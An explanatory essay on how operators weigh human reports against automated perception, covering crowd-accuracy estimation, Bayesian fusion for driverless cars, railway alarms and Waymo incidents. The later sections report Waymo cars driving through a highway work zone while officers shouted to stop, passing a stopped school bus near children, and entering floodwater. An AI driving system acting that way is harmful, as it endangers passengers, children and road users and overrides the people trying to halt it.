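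Social media companies have long favoured accurate reporters. According to Tubefilter (2022), YouTube started a programme in 2012 that included individual users it had picked for their accurate reports, or "flags". In 2014, The Daily Dot relayed a Wall Street Journal source's claim that YouTube removed or restricted about 90% of what these "super flaggers" marked. YouTube has since limited the programme to non-governmental organisations and government agencies. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, YouTube reviews these groups' flags first because they lead to action more often than the average user's.

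Point de Contact, a French organisation that receives reports of illegal online content, received 122,317 reports in 2025 and classed 45,086 pieces of content as illegal, according to INHOPE's *Point de Contact publishes 2025 transparency report*. The second figure is 37% of the first, but this is only a rough guide to accuracy because several reports may concern the same content.

Point de Contact is also a "trusted flagger" under the European Union's Digital Services Act, so platforms must give its notices priority. Better Internet for Kids' *Point de Contact transparency report 2025* records 29,640 notices sent and 28,800 pieces of content removed, a rate of 97%. Point de Contact's trained staff are probably more accurate than the public, but removal does not independently confirm that a notice was correct, since a platform may remove legal content because a trusted organisation complained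 about it.

Regulators can suspend trusted flaggers whose notices are inaccurate, but the public database of platforms' decisions is a poor way to check on these flaggers. Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin (2026) interviewed seven organisations for *There is literally zero funding*. One had sent tens of reports, but its representative thought that perhaps fewer than ten appeared in the database.

### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

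An operator wants to give more weight to people who are usually right, but it often doesn't know who was right. In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate the truth and each person's error rates together. According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), they wanted to work out patients' true responses from recorded answers.

Suppose three physicians, A, B and C, each read the same 1,000 notes from an AI scribe and mark the ones they think contain a mistake. Nobody knows which notes actually contain mistakes. The table groups the invented results by which physicians marked each note.

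| A | B | C | Number of notes | Majority vote | Final chance of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | Marked | Marked | 58 | Mistake | 93% |
| Marked | Marked | – | 66 | Mistake | 82% |
| Marked | – | Marked | 52 | Mistake | 69% |
| Marked | – | – | 84 | No mistake | 43% |
| – | Marked | Marked | 42 | Mistake | 14% |
| – | Marked | – | 114 | No mistake | 5% |
| – | – | Marked | 148 | No mistake | 3% |
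| – | – | – | 436 | No mistake | 1% |

The Dawid–Skene method reaches the last column in four steps, which *DAiSEE* (2016) sets out for a collection of labelled videos:

1. *Guess the truth.* A majority vote is a reasonable start. It gives 218 notes with a mistake and 782 without.
2. *Score each person against the guess.* Physician A marked 176 of the 218 notes and 84 of the 782 others, for a hit rate of 81% and a false alarm rate of 11%.
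3. *Guess the truth again, using these scores.* For each note, start with odds of 218 to 782 and apply Bayes' rule to each physician's answer. The 42 notes that only B and C marked now have a 54% chance of containing a mistake, although the majority vote had treated it as certain.
4. *Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.* From now on, a note with a 54% chance counts as 0.54 of a mistake when scoring the physicians.

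| Physician | Hit rate after the majority vote | False alarm rate after the majority vote | Final hit rate | Final false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 81% | 11% | 90% | 10% |
| B | 76% | 15% | 60% | 20% |
| C | 70% | 19% | 50% | 25% |

The final likelihood ratios are 9 for A, 3 for B and 2 for C. A note that only A marked is therefore more likely to contain a mistake than one that both B and C marked.

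Even without an answer key, the physicians' rates of agreement can show who is best at finding mistakes. If A and B marked notes at random, each at their usual rate, they would both mark about 73 notes. They both marked 124, which is 51 more. A and C agree on 32 more than chance would predict, and B and C on 16 more. If the physicians make their errors independently, only real mistakes can make them agree more often than chance. A's agreement with the others exceeds chance by the most, so A must be the best at finding those mistakes.

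This reasoning fails if people make the same errors. If B and C misread the same abbreviation, they will agree more often, and the method will overrate them and underrate A. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) explains that some later versions also estimate how difficult each case is. That helps when some notes are hard for everybody, but not much when two people share a misunderstanding.

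The method can also settle on a poor answer, especially if the first guess is bad. Some checked answers help prevent this. For instance, *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) started from 400 examples labelled by people when it used the method to combine the labels of two AI classifiers.

### Keeping a running score

If the operator does eventually find out which reports were right, it can use something much simpler. It counts each person's confirmed and refuted reports and calculates the share that it confirmed. To avoid trusting someone completely after one lucky report, it can start everyone with a few imaginary reports at the average accuracy:

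score = (confirmed + 1) ÷ (confirmed + refuted + 5)

This formula gives everyone one imaginary confirmed report and four refuted ones, so a new reporter starts with a score of 20%. One confirmed report raises the score to 33%. Someone with ten confirmed and two refuted reports has a score of 65%.

The score is easy to explain and update, but it depends on the base rate as well as the person's judgement. A Virginian who reported unploughed roads only during the January storm would have an almost perfect score, but the same person might have a mediocre one on ordinary days. The operator should therefore compare scores between people who report similar problems in similar conditions.

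A system that scores reporters should keep a separate count of reports it could not check. If Waze treated every crash report missing from official records as false, drivers on small roads would get low scores because the authorities watch those roads less closely.

Waze already ranks its users from one to six, but mainly by how far they drive and how much they edit its maps. In the New Jersey study, the odds that a crash alert matched a police record were about 42% higher for rank-five users than for rank-one users. This is a modest difference, which would raise a 15% chance of a match to 20%. The odds were 48% higher in the morning rush hour than at night, so the time of an alert was about as informative as the sender's rank.

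### Reporters with no track record

Both methods need several reports from the same person, but many people make only one. In research that Goodall cites, 35% of Waze users had submitted a single report. According to YouTube's *Why flagging matters* (2016), more than 90 million people had flagged videos since 2006, but only "over a third" of them had flagged more than one.

One report is weak evidence of a person's accuracy. In the ETH study, 22% of the employees who reported anything were wrong every time, but most of them had reported only one email, so ignoring them in future would be a mistake. The most active tenth of reporters were only about 5% more accurate than reporters as a whole, so experience made little difference.

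Another problem with applying the Dawid–Skene method to ordinary reports is how to count silence. Physicians A, B and C read every note, so an unmarked note meant they had seen no mistake. But a passenger who reports nothing may not have been watching the road, so counting that silence as a "no" would distort the estimates.

Rare failures make it even harder to learn whom to trust. The passenger in the first example had an excellent likelihood ratio of 300, but would still make about 33 false reports for every true one. They would make roughly one report per 1,000 situations and one correct report per 33,000. An operator that ignored anyone whose reports were less than 10% accurate would eventually ignore this passenger and everyone else equally good at spotting rare hazards.

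For these people, the operator has to rely on the average accuracy of similar reports, taking account of where and when they were made. It can also create test cases with known answers, as the company in the ETH study did with its simulated emails. This measures the hit rate of everyone who receives a test, including people who never report anything. A driverless-car company can't safely stage hazards for its passengers. It could show them recordings and ask what looks dangerous, but the phishing studies suggest that people recognise many more problems in a test than they report in ordinary life.

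## Combining a report with the system's own perception

When a passenger reports a hazard, a driverless car usually has its own evidence from cameras and other sensors. The two may disagree, so the car needs a way to weigh one against the other. Bayes' rule can do this if the operator knows the likelihood ratio of each.

Let m be the output of the car's perception system and r the passenger's report. Together, they change the odds of a hazard as follows:

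odds after m and r = odds before × (chance of both m and r if there is a hazard ÷ chance of both if there is none)

If m and r are conditionally independent, the chance of both is simply the chance of m times the chance of r, whether or not there is a hazard. The fraction then splits into two likelihood ratios:

odds after m and r = odds before × machine's likelihood ratio × passenger's likelihood ratio

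If they aren't independent, the last factor has to be the passenger's likelihood ratio in cases where the machine has produced that output, which is much harder to measure.

Suppose a car is driving down a flood-prone street where one trip in 1,000 meets deep water. The perception system classifies the road as clear. It does this on nearly every dry trip and in 5% of floods, so "clear" has a likelihood ratio of 0.05. The passenger then reports deep water, with the likelihood ratio of 300 from the earlier example. The odds of deep water are now:

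(1 ÷ 999) × 0.05 × 300 = 15 ÷ 999

The passenger's report raises the chance that the road isn't clear from about 0.005% to about 1.5%. That is a large increase, but the road is still probably clear.

Now suppose the system can't detect standing water at all, perhaps because a smooth, dark surface looks like wet tarmac on camera. It would classify the street as clear whether or not there was a flood, so its output carries no information and has a likelihood ratio of 1. The odds become 300 ÷ 999, or a chance of about 23%. The danger is about 15 times as likely as before, even though the system's output and the report are the same.

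### When to act

A 1.5% chance of deep water may be a good reason to slow down and a bad reason to make an emergency stop. Let C be the cost of acting when there is no hazard, and H the cost of failing to act when there is one. If the chance of a hazard is p, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C and driving on has an expected cost of p × H. Acting is better when the second cost is larger, which happens when:

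p > C ÷ (C + H)

Suppose driving into deep water does 200 units of harm, a needless slowdown does 1, and a needless emergency stop does 20 because another car may hit this one from behind. Slowing down is then worthwhile when the probability of deep water is above about 0.5%, and an emergency stop when it is above about 9%. The car should therefore slow down at 1.5% and make an emergency stop at 23%.

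This formula compares each action only with driving on, and assumes that the action prevents all the harm. If slowing down did that, no car would need to stop, so the table assumes that slowing down prevents half the harm and stopping prevents all of it.

| Action | Expected cost if the chance of deep water is 1.5% | Expected cost if it is 23% |
|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 3.0 | 46.2 |
| Slow down | 2.5 | 23.9 |
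| Emergency stop | 19.7 | 15.4 |

The best actions are the same as before, but the thresholds have moved. Slowing down is now worthwhile at a chance of about 1%, and an emergency stop becomes better than slowing down at about 16%.

The car should therefore respond to a report in stages, starting with actions that do little harm if the report is wrong, such as slowing down. Slowing down also gives the passenger and the sensors longer to look, and the car can recalculate the odds as it gets closer. The harm from a needless stop also depends on the place. In fast, heavy traffic, a needless emergency stop might do as much harm as the hazard itself, and stopping would then be better than driving on only if the chance of a hazard were above 50%.

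### Knowing when the machine is blind

The calculation is easy once the operator has the right numbers, but it is hard to know whether the system can detect the kind of hazard reported. Its average detection rate across all hazards can be high even if it cannot detect that kind.

Suppose 4% of hazards are deep water, and the system misses all of these but only 1% of the others. Its overall miss rate is 0.04 × 1 + 0.96 × 0.01, or about 5%. An operator that used this average for the flooded street would calculate a 1.5% chance of deep water instead of the correct 23%.

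To avoid this mistake, the operator has to test each kind of hazard separately, with many examples of each. A system that misses 5% of floods would still have about a 5% chance of detecting 59 in a row, so a perfect score on 59 recorded floods would only just support the claim that the system misses fewer than 5%.

Often the operator won't know whether the system can detect deep water at all. If there is a chance b that it can't, the chance that it classifies a flooded street as clear is b + (1 − b) × 0.05, which can replace 0.05 in the formula.

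| Chance that the system is blind to deep water | Chance of deep water after the passenger's report |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 4.2% |
| 25% | 7.9% |
| 50% | 13.6% |
| 75% | 18.6% |
| 100% | 23.1% |

With the losses in the previous table, the car should slow down in every row, and make an emergency stop if the chance of blindness is above about 60%. The operator can therefore be quite uncertain about blindness and still choose a sensible response.

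Overconfidence in the system's perception does more damage. If the operator assumed the system missed only one flood in 1,000, the chance of deep water after the report would be 0.03%, and the car would not even slow down. In this example, the car ignores the passenger's report at any assumed miss rate below about one in 30. An operator could guard against this by setting a minimum assumed miss rate for any hazard it has not tested thoroughly.

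Errors that the passenger and the system share cause the opposite problem. Suppose the system does detect water, with a likelihood ratio of 20, and the passenger reports it too. Multiplying their ratios gives an 86% chance of deep water. But shiny tarmac could fool both, as the puddle fooled two passengers. If passengers report 10% of the dry streets that fool the system, and still report 30% of floods, their likelihood ratio falls from 300 to 3, and the chance of deep water falls to about 6%.

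### Experiments with people and image classifiers

Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021) tested the multiplication rule on photographs in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*. They first calibrated the model, adjusting its probabilities so that, for example, labels with a probability of 80% were right about 80% of the time. Then, for each possible label, they multiplied the model's probability by the chance that a person would give the observed answer if that label were correct.

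In one case, a person labelled a distorted picture of a bear as a dog. The model gave "bear" a probability of 86%, which calibration reduced to 78%. Combining this with the person's label lowered it further to 74%, so the combined answer was still correct.

The combination made fewer errors than either the person or the model on both sets of photographs:

| Photographs | Person's error rate | Model's error rate | Combined error rate |
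|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H (ten categories) | 4.62% | 6.10% | 2.85% |
| ImageNet-16H (16 categories, distorted images) | 9.99% | 11.1% | 6.62% |

Kerrigan and colleagues could fit the method using as few as ten photographs with known answers, partly because their estimates of people's error rates started from the assumption that people were about as accurate as the model. They also extended the Dawid–Skene method to make a version that needs no known answers.

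They then changed how confident the model was without changing any of its labels. The combination's error rate approached the model's own when the model was overconfident, because the person's answer hardly counted, and approached the person's when the model was underconfident. Two equally accurate perception systems can therefore make very different use of a passenger's report.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) studied when a person and a model together do better than two people or two models in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*. They collected 28,997 classifications by 145 people of 1,200 photographs with four levels of distortion, and compared them with the output of five image classifiers.

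Mixed pairs had an advantage because their members tended to find different pictures difficult. The estimated correlation between the underlying scores of a person and a classifier was about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 for two people and between 0.65 and 0.75 for two classifiers. Because a person's and a classifier's scores are still correlated, multiplying their likelihood ratios would somewhat overstate the evidence when the two agree. Mixed pairs were the best choice only when the person and the classifier were about equally accurate. Pairing a person with AlexNet, the weakest classifier, was sometimes worse than pairing two people.

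The range of useful partners may be wider than this suggests. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (Yáñez, Luo and colleagues, 2025) combined judgments with logistic regression, a simple statistical method that learns how much weight to give each team member. One task used the most distorted photographs from the same collection, on which most of the classifiers beat people. In the other, neuroscientists and three versions of Llama 2, a language model, saw 100 pairs of research summaries and chose the one in each pair that had the real results. The models did slightly better than the experts, but adding a person improved every team of one or more machines in both tasks.

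Yáñez and colleagues chose models that were only a little better than the experts, because a person might have nothing to add to a far better machine. Language models have improved greatly since Llama 2, so people may already have nothing to add on many tasks. This matters less for passengers, who can help when the car meets something it can't detect, even if they are no better than the car on an average road.

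Asking people how sure they are may also help, but the evidence is mixed. Steyvers and colleagues found that including people's ratings of "low", "medium" or "high" confidence raised accuracy on the most distorted photographs from 73.8% to 74.8%. Yáñez and colleagues found no benefit from confidence on those photographs. In the neuroscience task, however, adding a person no longer reliably helped when the researchers ignored each team member's confidence.

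These error rates don't apply to passengers. People in the photograph experiments answered every question, and each category appeared equally often. But passengers decide whether to say anything, and most of the time there is no hazard to report.

### People as robot sensors

Robotics researchers have studied a closer equivalent, in which a robot uses what a person tells it to update its estimate of the world. In *Probabilistic Human-Robot Information Fusion*, Kaupp (2008) used "Human Sensor Models" to turn people's observations into probabilities that a robot could combine with its own measurements. In one demonstration, a ground vehicle, an uncrewed aircraft and two human operators built a shared description of a natural environment.

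People rarely give exact measurements, so the robot also has to interpret vague categories such as "near the building". Ahmed, Sample and Campbell (2013), in *Bayesian Multicategorical Soft Data Fusion for Human–Robot Collaboration*, modelled these with the softmax function, which gives the probability of each description at a given location. "Near" might be very likely two metres from the building, less likely at ten and very unlikely at 100. The robot can then use Bayes' rule to update the probability of each location on its map.

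*HARPS* (2021) describes a drone that uses the fusion rule to search for a moving target, assuming that its own sensor readings and the human's answers are conditionally independent. In simulation, the drone caught the target within ten minutes in 82% of 250 searches with a simulated human helper and 63% of 250 searches without one. The helper answered 90% of the drone's questions, and 90% of those answers were correct.

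The researchers also varied the helper's accuracy and the accuracy that the drone assumed. A helper who was right half the time gave no significant benefit, since the answers were effectively random. The drone did slightly better when it underestimated the helper's accuracy than when it overestimated it. The researchers ran only 50 searches for each combination, but this result suggests that an operator with little data on its passengers should start with a cautious estimate of their accuracy.

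A report may also be accurate but about something else. A passenger who says "there's deep water" might be looking at the next lane or a side street. *Probabilistic Semantic Data Association for Collaborative Human-Robot Sensing* (Wakayama and Ahmed, 2021) shows how a robot can allow for this. The robot considers that the report could describe any one of the objects it is looking for, or none of them, and weighs these possibilities by how well the report fits its existing estimates. Earlier methods often assumed a fixed chance of error, which could make the robot give too little weight to a report that matched its other evidence.

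This approach needs care when the system cannot perceive the hazard. If the car is wrongly certain that the road ahead is clear, a report of deep water will seem to fit the side street better, so the car may discount the warning.

Robots can also ask questions. In *Closed-loop Bayesian Semantic Data Fusion for Collaborative Human-Autonomy Target Search* (2018), a "cop" robot searched a mock house for a "robber" robot while a person watched security cameras. The person could volunteer information, answer the robot's yes-or-no questions, or do both. The robot generally finished sooner with answers alone than with volunteered information alone, although volunteered information was better than none. At one point the person mistakenly gave a series of false reports, which quickly moved the robot's estimate to the wrong place, but later reports corrected it. Only about 15 runs involved a person.

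A question is useful only if the answer could change what the robot does. Kaupp's robots asked for help only when the expected benefit of an answer outweighed the burden of getting it. On the flooded street, the best action without an answer has an expected loss of 2.5 units if the system can detect water and 15.4 if it can't. A perfect answer is worth no more than that loss, so asking is worth about six times as much effort when the system can't detect water.

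For a passenger, the question might be "Is the water above the kerb?" But a question can direct attention to the wrong thing, as the captain's question about smoke did at Kegworth.

### Language models and spoken reports

Older systems often made people choose words from a fixed list, which a passenger shouting a warning can't do. *Spatial Language Likelihood Grounding Network for Bayesian Fusion of Human-Robot Observations* (Sitdhipol, Sukprasongdee and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to extract the object, the landmark and the relation between them from ordinary typed sentences such as "The bag is in front of Building 8." The model got 97.7% of the sentences right, although about a third contained a typing error.

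A second model then estimated what "in front of" meant on that map. It was trained on judgments from 56 crowdworkers and learned, for example, that a building with several entrances may have several fronts. The robot combined these probabilities with its own camera readings to search for a suspicious bag.

| Information that the robot used | Average number of steps in 150 simulated searches |
|---|---|
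| Person's reports and robot's camera | 1,054 |
| Person's reports only | 1,804 |
| Robot's camera only | 2,021 |

Combining the person's reports with the robot's own perception roughly halved the search for the bag compared with the robot alone. But the person saw the bag's true position on a map whenever the bag was in view of a security camera. The experiment therefore tested whether the robot could handle vague language, and gives little idea of how it would handle a report from someone who had misidentified what they saw.

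Vision-language models, which process images and text together, could connect a passenger's words to what the car's cameras show. *Vision and Language* (2026) investigates two uses. One is a fast, general indicator of danger that doesn't depend on a fixed list of hazard types. The other uses passenger-style instructions about visible parts of the scene to limit how the car may move over the next short stretch. "Stay left of that puddle" can be useful even if nobody knows how deep the puddle is.

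These models may also detect indirect signs of a hazard. *Predicting Risks Before They Happen* (2025) presents PR-Reasoner, which takes five images from the car's viewpoint and tries to infer a danger that isn't visible yet. For example, if the car in front brakes, the model may infer an obstacle beyond it and recommend slowing down while staying in lane. On the flooded street, a similar model might detect that other cars are turning round.

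A second model that uses the same cameras may have the same blind spot, so a "clear" result from it should not count as fully independent evidence. The model may also be more likely to report water if the operator tells it what the passenger reported. One way to test for this is to give it the same images with and without a false report and compare the answers.

### Four ways to use a report

An operator can treat a report as a command, as evidence, as a reason to look again, or as a question for remote staff.

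| Use of the report | Response to "deep water ahead" | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | Stop | Works even if the machine is blind | Obeys false alarms, and the stop may itself be dangerous |
| Evidence | Recalculate the odds and choose the best action | Matches the response to the risk | Depends on likelihood ratios that the operator may not know |
| Trigger for a second look | Slow down and examine the road with another model or sensor | Costs little if the report is wrong | May repeat the first mistake |
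| Question to remote staff | Send the report and camera images to a person | Brings in someone who can talk to the passenger | Takes time, and the person may see only what the cameras show |

Slowing down and contacting remote staff work best together. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 140 metres in ten seconds, so it should slow down before the staff answer. They can then look for evidence the car doesn't have, such as a flood warning or a report from another driver.

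### Railway passenger alarms

Railways have had to decide how much control to give a passenger who raises an alarm. According to Railway News' *Europe's Rail Safety Transformed by EN 16334-1 Alarm Standard*, pulling a traditional emergency cord applies the emergency brakes at once, and the driver can't override them. The crew can find out what is wrong only after the train has stopped.

BSI's *Railway applications. Passenger alarm system. System requirements for mainline rail* sets out the newer European design, in which the alarm is mainly a message to the driver. The driver can keep the train moving or stop it somewhere safe. The train stops automatically if it is at a platform or if the driver doesn't acknowledge the alarm.

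Railway News' *EN 16334* explains that the driver can talk to the passenger to find out how serious the problem is. Operators can also set the system to apply the emergency brakes after a short delay unless the driver overrides them. If the train is standing at a station, the alarm may keep it from leaving, as Railway News' *Europe's Smart Rail Alarms* describes.

The evidence needed to justify a stop depends on how much harm stopping could do, which helps to explain these rules. Stopping at a platform does little harm, because passengers can get off and help can reach them, so even a weak report is enough. Stopping in a tunnel or on a bridge may make a fire or a medical emergency worse, so it makes sense for someone to check first. If the driver doesn't respond, nobody is checking and something may be wrong with the driver too, so stopping is a sensible default.

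A driverless car could follow the same pattern. When a passenger pressed the alarm, the car would slow down, open a voice line and start a short countdown. Remote staff could use that time to choose a better place to stop. If nobody answered, the car would stop by itself. The urban rail version of the standard, published by Slovenia's standards body (SIST, 2020), similarly covers a channel between passengers and either the driver or the operations control centre.

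The comparison has limits. A train driver is on board and can see the track directly, whereas remote staff may depend on the sensors that have just failed. Many train alarms also concern something inside the carriage, such as an illness or a fight, so driving on to the next station doesn't make a collision more likely, but a car that drives on after a report of deep water may go straight into it.

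### The right to stop

There is a good case for letting passengers stop the car and get out whatever the calculation recommends, without first having to prove that they are probably right. They bear much of the danger, and the operator's estimate is least reliable when its system can't detect the hazard. The operator also chooses C and H, and may give too much weight to delays and lost fares. Passengers may want to stop for reasons unrelated to the road, such as feeling ill or being afraid of someone else in the car.

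However, stopping can endanger other people, including cyclists and drivers behind the car, who did not agree to let the passenger decide. A stop on a level crossing could also kill the passenger. False alarms are also common, with about 33 for every correct report in the earlier example. If each one caused an emergency stop, the alarm might well do more harm than good.

A design can accommodate both arguments by letting the passenger decide whether the car stops and giving the car some control over where and how quickly. Pressing the button would always end the journey, but the car could clear a junction or leave a fast lane first. This is close to the "minimal risk condition" in California's rules, which requires a stable stop.

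This compromise needs one more rule, because a car that can't detect deep water may drive through it to reach the stopping place it rates as safest. If the passenger says where the hazard is, the car should look for a stopping place on the near side. If there isn't one, it should stop in its lane before the reported hazard, unless remote staff have independent evidence that the road is clear or stopping there would be more dangerous than the hazard.

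## Passengers and bystanders of driverless cars

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, gives passengers a button that ends the journey, although its software determines where the car stops. People outside the car have much less influence over it. The Passenger Safety Plan in Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, describes most of these controls. When Waymo filed the letter in January 2026, it was providing more than 450,000 paid trips a week. Its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles, according to a Waymo analysis in Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

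### Where each report goes

| Channel | Who can use it | Who or what receives it | Can it change what the car is doing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull over button | Passengers | The driving software | Yes, but the software picks the place |
| Support button or call | Passengers | An agent, typically within 60 seconds | Yes, because the agent can end the trip |
| Feedback form in the app | Passengers | Staff who review comments | No |
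| Website form | Anyone | Support staff, who follow up within 24 hours | No |
| Collision phone line, form or QR code | Witnesses and people in the collision | Staff who handle collisions | No |
| First-responder hotline | Police and fire crews | The Event Response team | Yes, and it can let the police drive the car |

A passenger in a Waymo car can press "Pull over" on the car's screen or in the phone app. The car confirms the request aloud and on the screen, then looks for a place to stop based on parking laws, traffic and its map of the road. Waymo uses the same method for ordinary drop-offs and for reaching a minimal risk condition, which is a stable stop made when the trip cannot or should not continue. A passenger who presses the button because the car has missed a hazard therefore relies on the same perception system to pull over safely.

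Waymo's Support button connects anyone in the car by voice to an agent who has live information about the trip. A sixty-second response time is good for a lost phone but poor for an immediate warning. If the button and the app both fail, Waymo's *Contact Support* advises passengers to keep their phone handy so the company can call them.

Support agents don't drive the car. A separate Remote Assistance team answers questions the car sends and gives it "information and suggestions". Event Response agents, who handle emergencies, can move a car remotely only in very limited circumstances, such as getting it out of a freeway lane and onto the shoulder, and only a very short distance at very low speed.

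Waymo's *Feedback* describes the slower channel, a form for comments on driving, routes and encounters with pedestrians and cyclists. When a passenger opens the form, the app attaches a timestamp and a screenshot. The timestamp is probably more useful, because it should help engineers find the car's own record of that moment, while the screenshot shows only the phone's screen. Waymo asks passengers to send complaints to Support instead, so two people who saw the same bad turn may report it to different places. Support agents create a categorised record of every contact, and Waymo uses these records to look for trends.

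Bystanders can give feedback on a Waymo car's driving through a web form, which asks for the place and time. After a collision, Waymo also offers witnesses a phone number and a QR code on each front door, but they can't scan the code once the car drives on, which it may do to find a safe place to stop. A light on its roof then signals that the software has registered the collision. This is a good feature because a witness who doesn't see the signal has a reason to call instead of assuming that the company knows.

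Police and fire crews get the most control. They can scan a code on the window to reach the hotline, or talk to Event Response agents through the car's speakers. The agents can authorise an officer to switch the car to manual mode and drive it. Waymo says it has trained more than 11,500 first responders in California.

### The attack in the Marina

Late on 9 May 2026, two men stopped a Waymo at a junction in San Francisco's Marina District with Sherman Watson in the front passenger seat. According to *Waymo Robotaxi Reportedly Remained Immobilized While Vandals Smashed Vehicle with Passenger Inside* (AI Incident Database, 2026), the car stayed where it was after one of the men grabbed the bumper, and remote support declined Watson's request to move it while the men smashed its windows and climbed on it. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Watson told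 the San Francisco Chronicle the attack lasted about ten minutes and he could not sound the horn.

Watson knew that the men were attacking the car. The car's sensors could presumably detect a person at the bumper, and driving software has to avoid hitting that person, whatever their intentions. The agent had to weigh Watson's judgement against the risk of driving into somebody.

Operators have good reasons to be cautious here. An agent looking through a car's cameras may not see a man crouching beside a wheel. If agents moved cars whenever a passenger asked, a malicious passenger could falsely report an attack to make the car drive at a pedestrian. Obeying people outside the car would be worse, since a robber could order it to stop and a prankster could block a street with several cars. Waymo's cars also stop, or remain stopped, when they detect that someone has tampered with their sensors.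 This prevents a car from driving with a covered camera, but it also lets an attacker hold the car in place.

In Gazetteer SF's *Viral incident shows passenger stuck in Waymo*, Phil Koopman, an expert on the safety of driverless cars who commented after earlier incidents in San Francisco, doubts that call-centre staff should be able to drive passengers away from danger. They would probably need more time to understand the situation than the passenger has. A small team of crisis specialists with full control of the car might do better, but the industry would then have to decide who is responsible for their actions. Getting out isn't always a solution either. In one of the earlier incidents, passengers got out while men were jumping on the car and were locked out.

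None of these arguments justifies denying passengers the horn. Sounding it, calling the police or playing a recorded warning through the outside speakers does little harm if the passenger is wrong, so even a weak report meets the previous section's threshold for these actions. Waymo's plan, filed less than four months before the attack, describes a screen on which passengers can sound the horn or signal that they urgently need help. But the wording, that riders "may be prompted" to do so, leaves unclear whether the control is always available. Passengers should be able to use an emergency control even if the car's software hasn't recognised the emergency.

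Waymo later refused to give Watson the car's video, saying the request had no proper legal justification. According to Barmann, the police could not seek a warrant for the video unless Waymo wanted to press charges. Watson therefore could not get what was probably the best evidence for his report. Barmann wrote in July that the company had done little about the danger to passengers in such attacks.

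### The loaded gun

In November 2026, Stefano Scalia found a loaded pistol in a Waymo in San Francisco and pressed the support button. KQED's *Waymo Says It’s Reviewing Customer Service After Passenger Finds Loaded Gun* recounts what he then posted on X. The first agent replied that Waymo does not allow weapons in its cars, implying that the gun was Scalia's. He pleaded with the agent to stop the car and transfer the call to someone more senior. The next agent asked what had happened and then, by Scalia's account, proposed to tell the police that he was in a Waymo with a gun. Scalia got out and called 911 to explain that he was unarmed and that the gun was still in the car.

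Waymo gave KQED a different account of the second conversation. It said an Event Response specialist reassured Scalia that he was innocent, and told the police that he had found the gun and was waiting outside the car, unarmed. The company thanked him for the report and said it was reviewing its customer support.

The two accounts conflict over what the specialist said, but the first agent's reported reply would have been a mistake in either case. Someone who had brought a gun into the car would have little reason to report it to the company, so the call was evidence that Scalia was telling the truth. The agent reportedly took it as a sign that a rule had been broken. Waymo also has cameras inside its cars, which it may use to find lost items. If they had recorded the previous rides, the company could have checked who left the gun, but the agent would not have needed to know that before stopping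 the car.

Small changes in wording matter when staff pass a report on. Police might respond very differently to "a passenger has found a gun" and "a passenger has a gun", and the second could get the passenger shot. An operator can reduce this risk by connecting the passenger directly to the emergency services, or by letting the passenger hear what the agent tells the police. Either step would also encourage future reports, since people who read Scalia's post may be less willing to call Support about something dangerous.

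Scalia asked an agent to stop the car even though passengers have a button for that. Someone sitting near a loaded pistol may not think to look for the button. The agent could have started by asking whether the passenger wanted to get out.

### Work zones and floods

In May 2026 Elliot Slade was riding in a Waymo on Highway 101 when it reached a construction zone. The car first tried to merge into other lanes, then drove through the cones and sped up, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026). Slade could see the signs, lights and cones. A highway patrol car followed, and Slade heard shouts of "Stop Waymo". The Waymo eventually left the work zone and exited into a residential area.

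The officers could clearly see what the car was doing and had the authority to stop it, but they had no quick way to tell it to stop. A hotline that starts with a code on the window is designed for a stationary car. Waymo recorded seven such cases on Bay Area roads in one day that month. It later recalled the software in almost 4,000 cars and restricted freeway trips while it worked on the problem.

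Waymos also drove into deeply flooded streets in San Antonio that spring. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that included the case of a passenger who escaped through a window after a Waymo drove into floodwater. Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles after several floods and restricted its service in severe weather.

As on the flooded street in the previous section, a passenger's report would have been most valuable if the car could not detect water. If the software had detected the water but wrongly classified it as shallow enough to cross, "there's water ahead" would have added no information. The passenger would have needed to report a sign of its depth, such as water above the kerb or another car stalled in the middle. A passenger could convey this in a short spoken report but not by pressing a button labelled "hazard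 ahead".

There may also be too little time, since a call to Support could still be ringing when the car reaches the water.

A report that comes too late to help one car can still help others in the fleet. Waymo says that when one of its vehicles meets an unplanned road closure, it can quickly route the rest of the fleet away from the area. A passenger's report of a flood could trigger the same response. A mistaken report would do little harm, because the other cars would only take a slightly longer route while staff checked the street.

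A resident might see the flood before any car arrives. The website form may be too slow for this, since an answer within 24 hours could come after the street has dried. Calling the city may work better. Waymo has arrangements with some public safety agencies to receive rapid notice of areas where emergency crews are working, so a warning from the public could reach the fleet through those agencies.

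### The school buses

On 22 September 2025 a Waymo in Atlanta approached a school bus from a side street. The bus had stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and down the other side. The American road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes the incident in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

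*Waymo recalls robotaxi software after school bus safety failures* (Wessling, 2025) reports that an Atlanta television station broadcast video that month of a Waymo passing a stopped school bus. On 17 October NHTSA opened an investigation, giving "Media Reports" as the reason. Its summary of failure reports had only one entry, a media report of the Atlanta incident, but NHTSA reasoned that there had probably been similar incidents before because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

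The Atlanta case prompted the school district in Austin, Texas, to review recordings from its buses. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall* reports that by December the district had found 20 illegal passings since the school year began in August. The buses' cameras film vehicles that pass while the stop arms are out, so the district did not have to rely on a child or a driver to notice and report them.

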